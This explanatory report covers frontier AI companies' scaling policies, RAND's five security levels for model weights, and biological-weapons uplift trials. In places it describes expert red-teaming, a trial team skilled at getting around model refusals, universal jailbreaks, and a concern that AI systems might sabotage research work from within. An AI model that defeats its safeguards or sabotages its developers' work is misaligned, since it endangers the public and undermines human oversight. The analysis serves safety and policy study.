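OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes it as similar in structure to METR's outline, though it uses different terms. OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model reached "high" for weapons if, for example, it could help someone with an introductory biology course make a known biological agent.

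OpenAI planned to test its models at least every time effective compute doubled, which takes 2.3 months at 35-fold annual growth, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. It relied on forecasts rather than a numerical buffer, because it recognised that work such as hardening security needs "adequate lead time". OpenAI had to harden its security by the time a model reached a high rating, and a forecast alone could trigger that work. Anthropic also forecast its models' abilities before each training run, but only to inform its executives and board.

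This work was triggered by the rating a model received before OpenAI added safeguards, many of which a thief could remove. Development had to stop only if a model reached, or was forecast to reach, a critical rating, and it could resume once safeguards had brought the risk down to high.

OpenAI was less specific than Anthropic about which attackers its security had to stop. It left that to its security team, giving the example of a highly persuasive model that would need protection from foreign disinformation groups. In another example, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model's hacking ability will become critical within six months. OpenAI would then stop developing the model until it had suitable safeguards. At average growth, Anthropic's buffer would have given about six months at most, and RAND allowed twice as long for its urgent measures. OpenAI also named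 its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a model with critical hacking ability, so such a model would threaten the company's defences.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought the biggest danger was that forecasts would fail in the most dangerous situations, when something changed abruptly. The research on emergent abilities supports him. A company could use a forecast to start security work early for an ability that was already improving, but the forecast would probably miss one that appeared without warning.

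### What the first year showed

Anthropic found its own rules hard to follow. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* described teams still working out which abilities should call for ASL-3 safeguards. A public log of changes kept by Anthropic (2026) includes an entry for 15 October 2024 that lists where the company had fallen short:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
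- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

The three days hardly matter, but the missing techniques could be important because a thief would use them. Leaving out one method with the fivefold gain that Davidson and colleagues found to be common would use up most of a sixfold buffer. Anthropic, though, judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low.

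Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffers central to its design, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. To know that an alarm sounds at one-sixth of the dangerous level, a developer has to forecast where that level is for an ability that no model has yet shown. The months in the table above are therefore the buffer Anthropic intended, which it had not measured.

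Anthropic said none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. It argued that the unmeasured buffer mattered little for now because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and accepted that it might need numerical predictions later. This defence is only partly convincing. Rough estimates may be enough while progress is smooth, but a buffer is most useful when an ability jumps, and Anthropic's own researchers had described such jumps in 2022.

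### Version 2.0 and its critics

The second version of the policy took effect the same day. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, calling it an aspiration that the science of testing could not yet support. It kept the fourfold trigger for full tests but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods.

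The longer interval allows more growth between full tests. If improvements after training bring threefold growth a year, they contribute a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Combined with a rise in effective compute of just under fourfold, total growth could reach 5.3-fold under the old interval and 6.9-fold under the new one. Only the first is within a sixfold buffer. Still, a thorough test every six months may be safer than a weak one every three, particularly when models are far from the threshold. If a model was just below the threshold, the policy allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of compliance, to limit further training until ASL-3 measures were ready.

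Version 2.0 set a stricter burden of proof by requiring staff to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements after training. They had to test versions without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. If they could not make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The company would then have to meet the ASL-3 security standard or find an equally strong stopgap, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it could do neither, it would delete the weights.

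Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy promised less protection against states. Version 1.0 had said that states should be unable to steal ASL-3 weights without significant expense. The new version no longer required ASL-3 security to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, on the grounds that further tests should confirm the model would not add much to what such states could already do. Anthropic called this a clarification. It expected to need security against states for models that could dramatically speed up AI research, but committed only to ASL-3 as a minimum.

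Self-copying no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards by itself. Anthropic now thought that reaching its original threshold didn't warrant those safeguards, and made that threshold a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic argued that the company had made its red lines vaguer. The critic said employees would now design tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model. Another commenter replied that the old policy had never fully specified any test. Both have a point. The old autonomy tasks were placeholders, but they came with a numerical pass mark that outsiders could have held the company to. The old policy had no such mark for biological weapons.

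The worry about the chief executive is harder to answer. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model was safely below a threshold. Before releasing the model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, but the policy did not require either body's approval. Anthropic also promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

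Other companies adopted the if-then design despite these problems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. Eleven of the policies covered weight security, and eight set conditions for halting development. Not all of the policies tied particular abilities to particular security measures. Google DeepMind's first framework listed dangerous abilities and a range of security options but, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, left the company to match them case by case.

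## 2024–2025: RAND's five security levels and how companies matched them to hazards

The first company policies were hard to turn into engineering requirements. For example, Anthropic had promised to harden its ASL-2 models against opportunistic attackers, but competent security teams could interpret that phrase very differently. RAND thought such differences were reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when society would bear much of the harm. In May 2024, it published a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level pairs a type of attacker with the measures that experts thought necessary to stop it.

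### How RAND built the scale

RAND took much of its evidence from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were security specialists from industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialized in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, government guidance and accounts of past attacks.

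The researchers first sorted attacks into five classes by the money, staff, skill, infrastructure and prior access behind them. Each class can do everything the class below it can. Because the classes describe operations, one country can appear in two of them. A leading state can run more than 100 fourth-class operations a year, but it reserves the fifth class for a handful of top priorities. Thiergart and colleagues later compared these fifth-class operations to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

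RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights and grouped them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, obtaining login details, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, access to isolated data or networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. RAND included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully. It also included a few that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, or that several experts said states had used in secret.

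Next, the experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An operation counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, since a real theft would usually combine several methods. RAND combined the answers into a rough consensus rather than strict averages, and discarded opinions that known attacks contradicted.

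RAND used the scores to help assign each defence to a security level. For instance, if a method scored above 1 for criminal syndicates but not for weaker attackers, the defence against it belonged in SL3. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for all three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them.

These scores are the experts' judgements, and some are firmer than others. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical intrusion, suppliers and human spies, which academics study less and fewer attackers use. They agreed that nobody really knew how to score attacks specific to AI.

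RAND also warned that its scores might understate what states can do. Analysts often rate a defence by estimating what it would cost to break, but a state that already owns the tools pays little to reuse them. RAND also assumed that the thief was a foreign government working in secret. It expected companies to have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically.

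### What each level adds

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial products, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, copies tracked, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
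| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Isolated storage, confidential computing, output limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Storage with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers |

Most of SL2 is ordinary good practice applied without gaps. A critical step is to gather all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, and many later measures depend on this. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

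At SL3, the security team has to assume that an attacker already has unauthorized access. Staff therefore work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and as little code as possible can access the weights directly. Measures against a disloyal employee also reduce the risk from an outsider who has stolen an employee's login.

SL4 requires a bigger change because, at this level, RAND did not trust software alone to protect the most critical points. Confidential computing, for example, uses processor features to protect the weights while the model is running. The experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next strategic step, and RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not ready for production use in mid-2024.

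Experts disagreed about limiting how much data can leave a system that holds weights. Some called limits incredibly useful, and others thought them ineffective. Limits work because weights are enormous and written answers are tiny. Suppose each user receives 200 bytes of text per second. A system serving 500 users at once could be capped at 100 kilobytes per second, and copying one terabyte at that rate would take 116 days. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 200 megabytes per second, enough to copy the same file in 83 minutes. Splitting the service across separately capped machines helps only if a thief can't take over many of them at once. These invented figures suggest that a limit is much more useful for a research cluster than for a popular product, which may partly explain the disagreement.

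RAND also asked for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. But these figures only hold if the layers are independent. If there is a 5% chance that one corrupt administrator can open every layer, the overall risk can't fall below 5%, however many layers the company adds.

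A company that meets a security level can still lose its weights to the kind of attacker the level is meant to stop. RAND defined SL4 as security that can likely thwart *most* standard operations by leading states. If a system stops 90% of attempts, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND noted that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, but its levels don't specify how many attempts a system must withstand. A developer whose model would attract several states may therefore need a higher level than a developer whose model would attract only one, even if the states are equally skilled.

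### Feasibility of the top levels

RAND said SL5 was "currently not possible". It had avoided measures that needed entirely new research, but several of those it included still had to be developed, and it expected companies to need help from national security agencies. Serving customers was the hardest part, because a model that answers the public needs some outside connection, whereas a company can keep stored weights on a network without one. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and let only narrowly defined requests in and answers out.

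RAND allowed about five years for such defences. It generally advised companies to get one level working well before spending heavily on the next, but said that those needing to climb several levels in a few years should start the slow parts of the higher levels straight away. The second piece of advice suits frontier developers better, because a jump in ability could move them from needing SL2 to needing SL4 faster than they could rebuild a data centre.

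The experts disagreed most about whether the top levels would work. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an operation that a state had made a top priority. If the second group is right, a developer can't solve the problem just by starting early. RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between these views, so completing the SL5 list would give a company good reason to feel safer but wouldn't prove that it is safe from the strongest states.

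### How companies matched levels to abilities

RAND left it to others to decide, for example, whether a model that helps with biological weapons needs protection from criminal syndicates or from states. But it mentioned that developers could apply strong measures by default to potentially risky models they had not yet assessed.

Google used RAND's levels most directly. The second version of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommended a level for each of its capability thresholds, as a minimum for the whole field. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April 2026. The table compares it with other companies' policies. The entries for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI follow the wording METR collected in December 2025.

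| Company | Ability that triggers the requirement | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or manipulation | "SL2+" |
| | Substantial acceleration of AI research | SL3 |
| | Full automation of AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
| OpenAI | "High" in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | One list of practices; no attacker named |
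| | "Critical" in any of these | Halt development until a standard exists |
| Microsoft | High risk | Stop most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| | Critical risk | Strongest safeguards, still in need of development |
| Meta | High risk | Access for a core research team, with protection against theft |
| | Critical risk | Access for a few experts, with protection as far as practicable |
| Amazon | Any critical threshold | Measures against unauthorised access; no attacker named |
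| xAI | None; applies generally | Stop a motivated non-state thief |

SL2+ is Google DeepMind's extension of RAND's SL2. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks, insider-risk teams and staff who hunt for intruders around the clock. The previous version of the company's framework, from September 2025, recommended plain SL2 for a model that could help with biological weapons. That recommendation left out insiders, although the company said its actual security might exceed the recommendations. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, welcomed the higher standard but criticised the company's continued reliance on internal judgement.

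SL2+ still lacks important measures to prevent "unilateral access", meaning that one person can reach the weights alone. Google DeepMind lists these measures as a possible addition at SL3. Background checks make a company less likely to hire a thief, and requiring two people to approve access also helps if a trusted employee later turns against the company.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) takes a simpler approach, requiring the same security standard for all three kinds of High ability. METR's excerpts give the standard's main headings, which include access management, operational security and several layers of defence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes some of OpenAI's measures, which include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring approval by several people and limiting the rate of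 access. It names neither a RAND level nor a class of attacker.

To judge a company's security, outsiders need to know both which attackers it aims to stop and what measures it uses. An auditor can check whether a company encrypts its weights, but that doesn't show whether its measures are enough to stop a criminal syndicate. If the company only promises to stop such a syndicate, its goal is clear, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has succeeded. RAND's report contains both goals and measures. Google DeepMind adopted only the goals, saying it expects the right measures to change, while OpenAI and Amazon mostly describe measures.

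Companies' level numbers can also mislead, because they don't always match RAND's. Level 2 of the Emirati company G42's own scale should make it "highly unlikely" that even a state-sponsored organisation could obtain the weights, whereas a determined criminal gang might still succeed at RAND's SL2.

### OpenAI's missing standard

OpenAI had not written a security standard for Critical models when it published its 2025 framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, noted that the company had not yet decided how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

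On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had begun to tighten security during Astra's development, including by strengthening the protection and encryption of the weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, said the company still planned to revise the framework. OpenAI had let some Astra training and testing continue under new security requirements, while many other workloads remained paused until they met those requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later.

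That was 27 days after OpenAI first thought the model might be Critical, too little time to build the isolated facilities that RAND thought necessary against the most capable states. The rule to halt development was meant to cover this gap, but a halt does not protect weights that already exist, and OpenAI had not specified in its framework which attackers it would have to protect them from.

### Why the same hazard draws different levels

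Some of the differences between companies come from how they define the hazard. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. Meta asks whether a model would uniquely enable an attack.

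These baselines diverge over time. Suppose someone publishes an open-weight model that can coach a novice through making a known pathogen. A new closed model with the same ability would still cross OpenAI's threshold, which compares it with the tools of 2021. It might not cross Meta's, because an attacker could use the open model instead. A fixed baseline prevents a company from relaxing its safeguards each time a rival releases something dangerous. For weight security, though, the moving baseline seems the better guide, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download an equally capable one. The company would have to check that the public model is as capable, including after further training.

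Google DeepMind's fixed baseline has exceptions with a similar effect. The company may accept weaker security if publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker protection, if its security matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The second exception is hard to defend, because two companies with equally dangerous models could each point to the other's weak security, and neither would have to improve.

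Google DeepMind argues that its recommendations will have limited social value unless the whole field follows them. This is partly right, but how right depends on how many companies have equally dangerous models. Suppose five do, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is 67%. If one company cuts its own risk to 2%, that chance falls only to 60%, but if all five do so, it falls to 10%. If only two companies have such a model, one company's improvement cuts the chance from 36% to 22%, and if only one does, from 20% to 2%. The argument is therefore weakest for the first developer to reach a dangerous ability, which also has the least time to prepare.

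Cost also affects the security levels companies choose. Google DeepMind weighs security against "costs to innovation", and Meta limits its promise for critical models to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Cost is a legitimate reason to choose between equally effective measures, but it doesn't change which attackers would want the model. A company that lowers its target because of cost therefore accepts a greater risk of theft and should state how much greater.

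### Whether the level should follow the harm or the thief

A developer could base a model's security level on how much harm the model might do or on who is likely to steal it. Google DeepMind considers both and explains each threshold, so its choices are easier to test than those of companies that publish only a requirement.

For biological weapons, Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ rather than SL3, mostly because of who might try to steal the weights. It accepts that stolen weights could be highly damaging because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. But the people who would gain the most from the model's help have low or medium resources, and Google DeepMind thinks they are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of a criminal syndicate.

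This argument is weak because the person who steals the weights need not be the person who uses them. A criminal gang could sell them, and an angry employee could post them online, as users did with LLaMA. Suppose terrorists have a 1% chance per year of stealing a model themselves, while criminals and insiders have a combined 20% chance. If one in ten of those thefts ends with terrorists getting a copy, this indirect route adds about 2% per year, twice the direct risk. These figures are invented, but the indirect risk could easily be the larger one. Google DeepMind's additions to SL2 reduce this risk, particularly from insiders. They also make its stated reason for stopping short of SL3 less convincing, because the additions are aimed at the kind of thieves SL3 is meant to stop.

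Microsoft's requirement fits this threat better because it is meant to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders once a model reaches high risk. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also covers organised criminals and employees.

For hacking, Google DeepMind bases its recommendation mostly on the harm a stolen model could do. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model, which on its own would point to SL4 or higher. It recommends SL2+ anyway because defenders could use AI to find and fix weaknesses, and society could adapt after a theft. This argument is much stronger for a released model than for one still in training or internal deployment. Defenders who already have the model may be able to keep up with a thief, but someone who steals the weights months before release gets to use the model first.

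Automated AI research is the clearest case for strong security, because states are the most capable thieves and also have the computing power to exploit a stolen model. Google DeepMind warns that a thief with enough computing power could quickly use a model that can automate AI research to develop far more capable ones. The company recommends SL4, which by RAND's definitions would protect against states' standard operations. Protecting against the top-priority operations that a model this important might attract would take SL5.

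Both considerations can go into one estimate. For each possible attacker, the developer multiplies the expected number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds at a given security level, and the harm that would follow, including harm by anyone who later gets a copy. It then adds up the results. Nobody has reliable numbers, but even rough ones would show why a low level might be acceptable. A terrorist group may score low because it can't steal the weights, and a state may score low for biological weapons because it already has experts. A criminal gang that would do no harm with the model can still score high if it is likely to sell the weights.

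A developer can't protect each ability separately, because all of a model's abilities are in the same weights. If a model needs SL2+ for biology and SL3 for AI research, the weights need SL3. The differences between hazards therefore matter most when a model has crossed one threshold but not the others.

That makes the order of the thresholds important, and Google DeepMind's threshold for SL3 could come late. A model reaches it once the company has used the model to speed up AI progress substantially, so by then the model has been running inside the company for some time. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds, which could give it notice, but it may not choose specific security measures until a model reaches the main threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, sets its lower threshold for self-improvement at a model that matches a capable research assistant. It wants to have made significant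 progress on large security investments by then, so that they are in place before a model can automate the research entirely.

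## 2024–2025: Biological weapons tests and the first upgrade in security

The ability to help with biological weapons was the first dangerous ability that led Anthropic to move a model to a higher security standard. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which aims to stop criminals, terrorists and most other non-state thieves. Anthropic did this because it could no longer show that the model was safe without this protection, though it had not found that the model was dangerous enough to need it.

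The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic compared what such people could do, given funding and up to a year, with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Nobody can safely run this comparison as an experiment, and a year is longer than the gap between many model releases. Developers therefore use substitutes that each leave out part of the problem.

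### Four kinds of test

The cheapest substitute is a set of exam questions about biology. These questions are better at ruling out danger than at proving it, because the answers are also in textbooks and laboratory work requires more than knowing them.

Troubleshooting questions, such as why an experiment failed, come closer to testing what researchers learn by experience. On the best-known set, the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model scored 43.8% and virologists scored 22.1% in their own specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review. Both scores look low because test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list, and a single error loses the mark. If each list had five statements and errors were independent, a person who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would score 22%, and one who did so 85% of the time would score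 44%. The model did better than the virologists, but its advantage on each statement may be modest.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that combine biology and programming, not just answer questions. Leading models match or exceed experts on these tasks. In a separate demonstration, a laboratory robot successfully carried out a routine procedure written by a model. Robots could eventually replace some of the manual skill that novices lack.

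In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, try to get dangerous help from it and judge how useful that help would be. They can notice advances that a fixed test doesn't cover. But their judgments are opinions, which makes models hard to compare, and an expert may fill in gaps in an answer without accounting for the fact that those gaps would stop a novice.

An uplift trial measures how much the model helps people by comparing a group that has only the internet with a group that also has the model. This kind of test matches the wording of the threshold most closely, but trials are expensive and usually small, and most stop once participants have written a plan, because laboratory work takes weeks.

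For weight security, testers also need to use a version of the model without refusals or filters, as a thief would. Some of the best-known trials did not do this.

### The first uplift trials

Two teams published uplift trials in January 2024, and neither found a significant effect. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Each participant had up to five hours to write answers to five tasks on successive stages of creating a biological threat. The expert graders did not know who had used the model.

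On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. Only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. This may partly explain why they gained more than the students, and it makes the student results a poor guide to what novices could do with stolen weights.

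Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some critics also objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. Researchers make such corrections when they run many comparisons, because at the usual 5% level about one in twenty will look significant by chance. With ten comparisons, a common method requires each to reach 0.5%. This reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. For a developer deciding how well to guard its weights, missing a real danger is probably worse than a false alarm.

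RAND's trial was smaller but gave participants much more time. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a 2023 language model. The teams worked for seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

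The overall score was the square root of the product of the biology and operations scores, so good logistics could not make up for very poor biology. One plan that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations got 2.37 overall, below the simple average of 2.88.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. But the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack.

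A team's membership mattered more than its access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different skills, and one whose members were good at getting around models' refusals scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. They attributed the score to the team's diligent reading of published research, not to the model. The team's plan also did not go through the formal review, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the trial is better evidence about the risk from a public product than about the risk from stolen weights.

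RAND later published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. The two RAND publications conflict less than they seem to, partly because models had improved in between. They also used different kinds of evidence, since an example shows that a model can give guidance, while a trial measures how much better people do with a model than without one.

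### May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under its older ASL-2 standard. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the model was still far enough below the CBRN threshold for that standard, but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. The company decided to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model even if tests had not shown this was necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected the first version to need correcting.

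The published results of the uplift trial for the next model, Opus 4, are brief. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it. These are ratios of test scores with and without the model, and they don't measure how much more likely an attack would be to succeed. An uplift of 2.53 times could mean a rise from 10% of the marks to 25%, which might still be too low for a workable plan, or from 30% to 76%.

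Other evidence also suggested a change. Opus 4 clearly beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some related tests, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. However, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2025 Anthropic laboratory trial that found no evidence of uplift, though the trial had only eight participants.

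Anthropic's policy required its staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. They could not show this for Opus 4, and the company released the model under ASL-3 on 22 May. Anthropic was still studying whether Opus 4 needed that standard and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if not. It ruled out Opus 4 reaching the next threshold, which concerns help for state weapons programmes, and judged Sonnet 4 to be well short of the first threshold. Critics doubted that Anthropic could be so sure about Sonnet 4, given that models were already beating virologists on some of the best available tests.

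The security was ready in time because Anthropic had started early. It described its system for approving access to weights in July 2023, and in October 2024 it published a longer list of planned ASL-3 measures, many already in place. Opus 4 was released seven months after that list, but only about three months after the model that first raised concern. If Anthropic had started only after that warning and needed the same seven months, Opus 4's weights would have gone about four months without adequate protection. In 2026, Anthropic credited its policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards.

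### What the new security consisted of

The ASL-3 standard for deployment relies heavily on classifiers that block help with biological weapons. To meet the security standard, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. The main ones were these:

| Control | How it works | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights | Copying a very large file before anyone notices |
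| Two-party control | An employee logs in with a physical key, gives a reason and needs a second person's approval; access then expires | Theft through one disloyal employee or one stolen account |
| Approved software only | Company devices block programs that are not on an approved list | Running malware on a laptop |
| Stricter code review | Staff sign their changes cryptographically, and some changes need extra reviewers | Tampering with the software around the weights |
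| Monitoring and decoys | Automated alerts flag unusual access, and fake targets attract intruders | Moving around unnoticed after a break-in |

The limits on outgoing data were the most experimental measure. Anthropic called them preliminary and hoped to eventually lower them enough that a thief who had already broken in would struggle to copy the weights before being detected. It also saw them as a step towards keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

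Security and related work occupied 5.2% of Anthropic's staff, just inside the 5–10% the company had expected ASL-3 to require. Outside auditors had reviewed the early design and suggested important improvements. But the company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and it didn't publish how many there were. An outsider therefore can't judge from the list of measures alone how much harder the weights had become to steal.

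### The change to the insider rule

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights, a change it described as a minor revision. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded every sophisticated insider, whether or not a state had compromised them. The policy defined this group as insiders who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

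Critics thought the exemption could be large, since outsiders didn't know how many employees it covered. Hackers also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineers may also fail to stop the criminal gangs that ASL-3 still covers. The timing also suggested that Anthropic's security might not have met the old standard. That remains a suspicion, because the company could have used temporary measures to comply until the rule changed.

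A later dispute showed how loosely "insider" was defined. Critics had taken it to mean Anthropic's own staff, but it could also be read to include people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. One critic estimated the excluded group at 50 to 100 people on the narrow reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on the broad one. If each person independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be below 1% with 75 people and 22% with 2,500.

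Anthropic gave its reasons on the last page of the policy. The biological danger it had in mind required many people to have access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but for those models the company was mainly worried about the AI system sabotaging its work from within.

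The comparison with jailbreaks leaves out how long each problem lasts. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak, but if one employee posted the weights online, many people would permanently have the unguarded access that the company feared. Anthropic's argument about AI research is also incomplete, because a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

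The practical effect was probably smaller than the change in wording suggests. Anthropic kept two-party control, which works against the people the rule excluded, but the company no longer had to show that it was highly protected against them.

### Later trials of the same generation of models

The largest laboratory trial so far began a month after the release of Opus 4 and included that model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

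Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the model users succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through each task. Combining all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

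The trial was less informative than its size suggests because the tasks were so hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants also didn't use the models as fully as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More skilled users might have gained more. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so they avoided obstacles a real attacker would face.

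Models made a much bigger difference on tasks that people can finish at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

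Both trials used models from 2025, so the models' age doesn't explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. A more likely explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, and that novices can't always tell when an answer is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with roughly that background.

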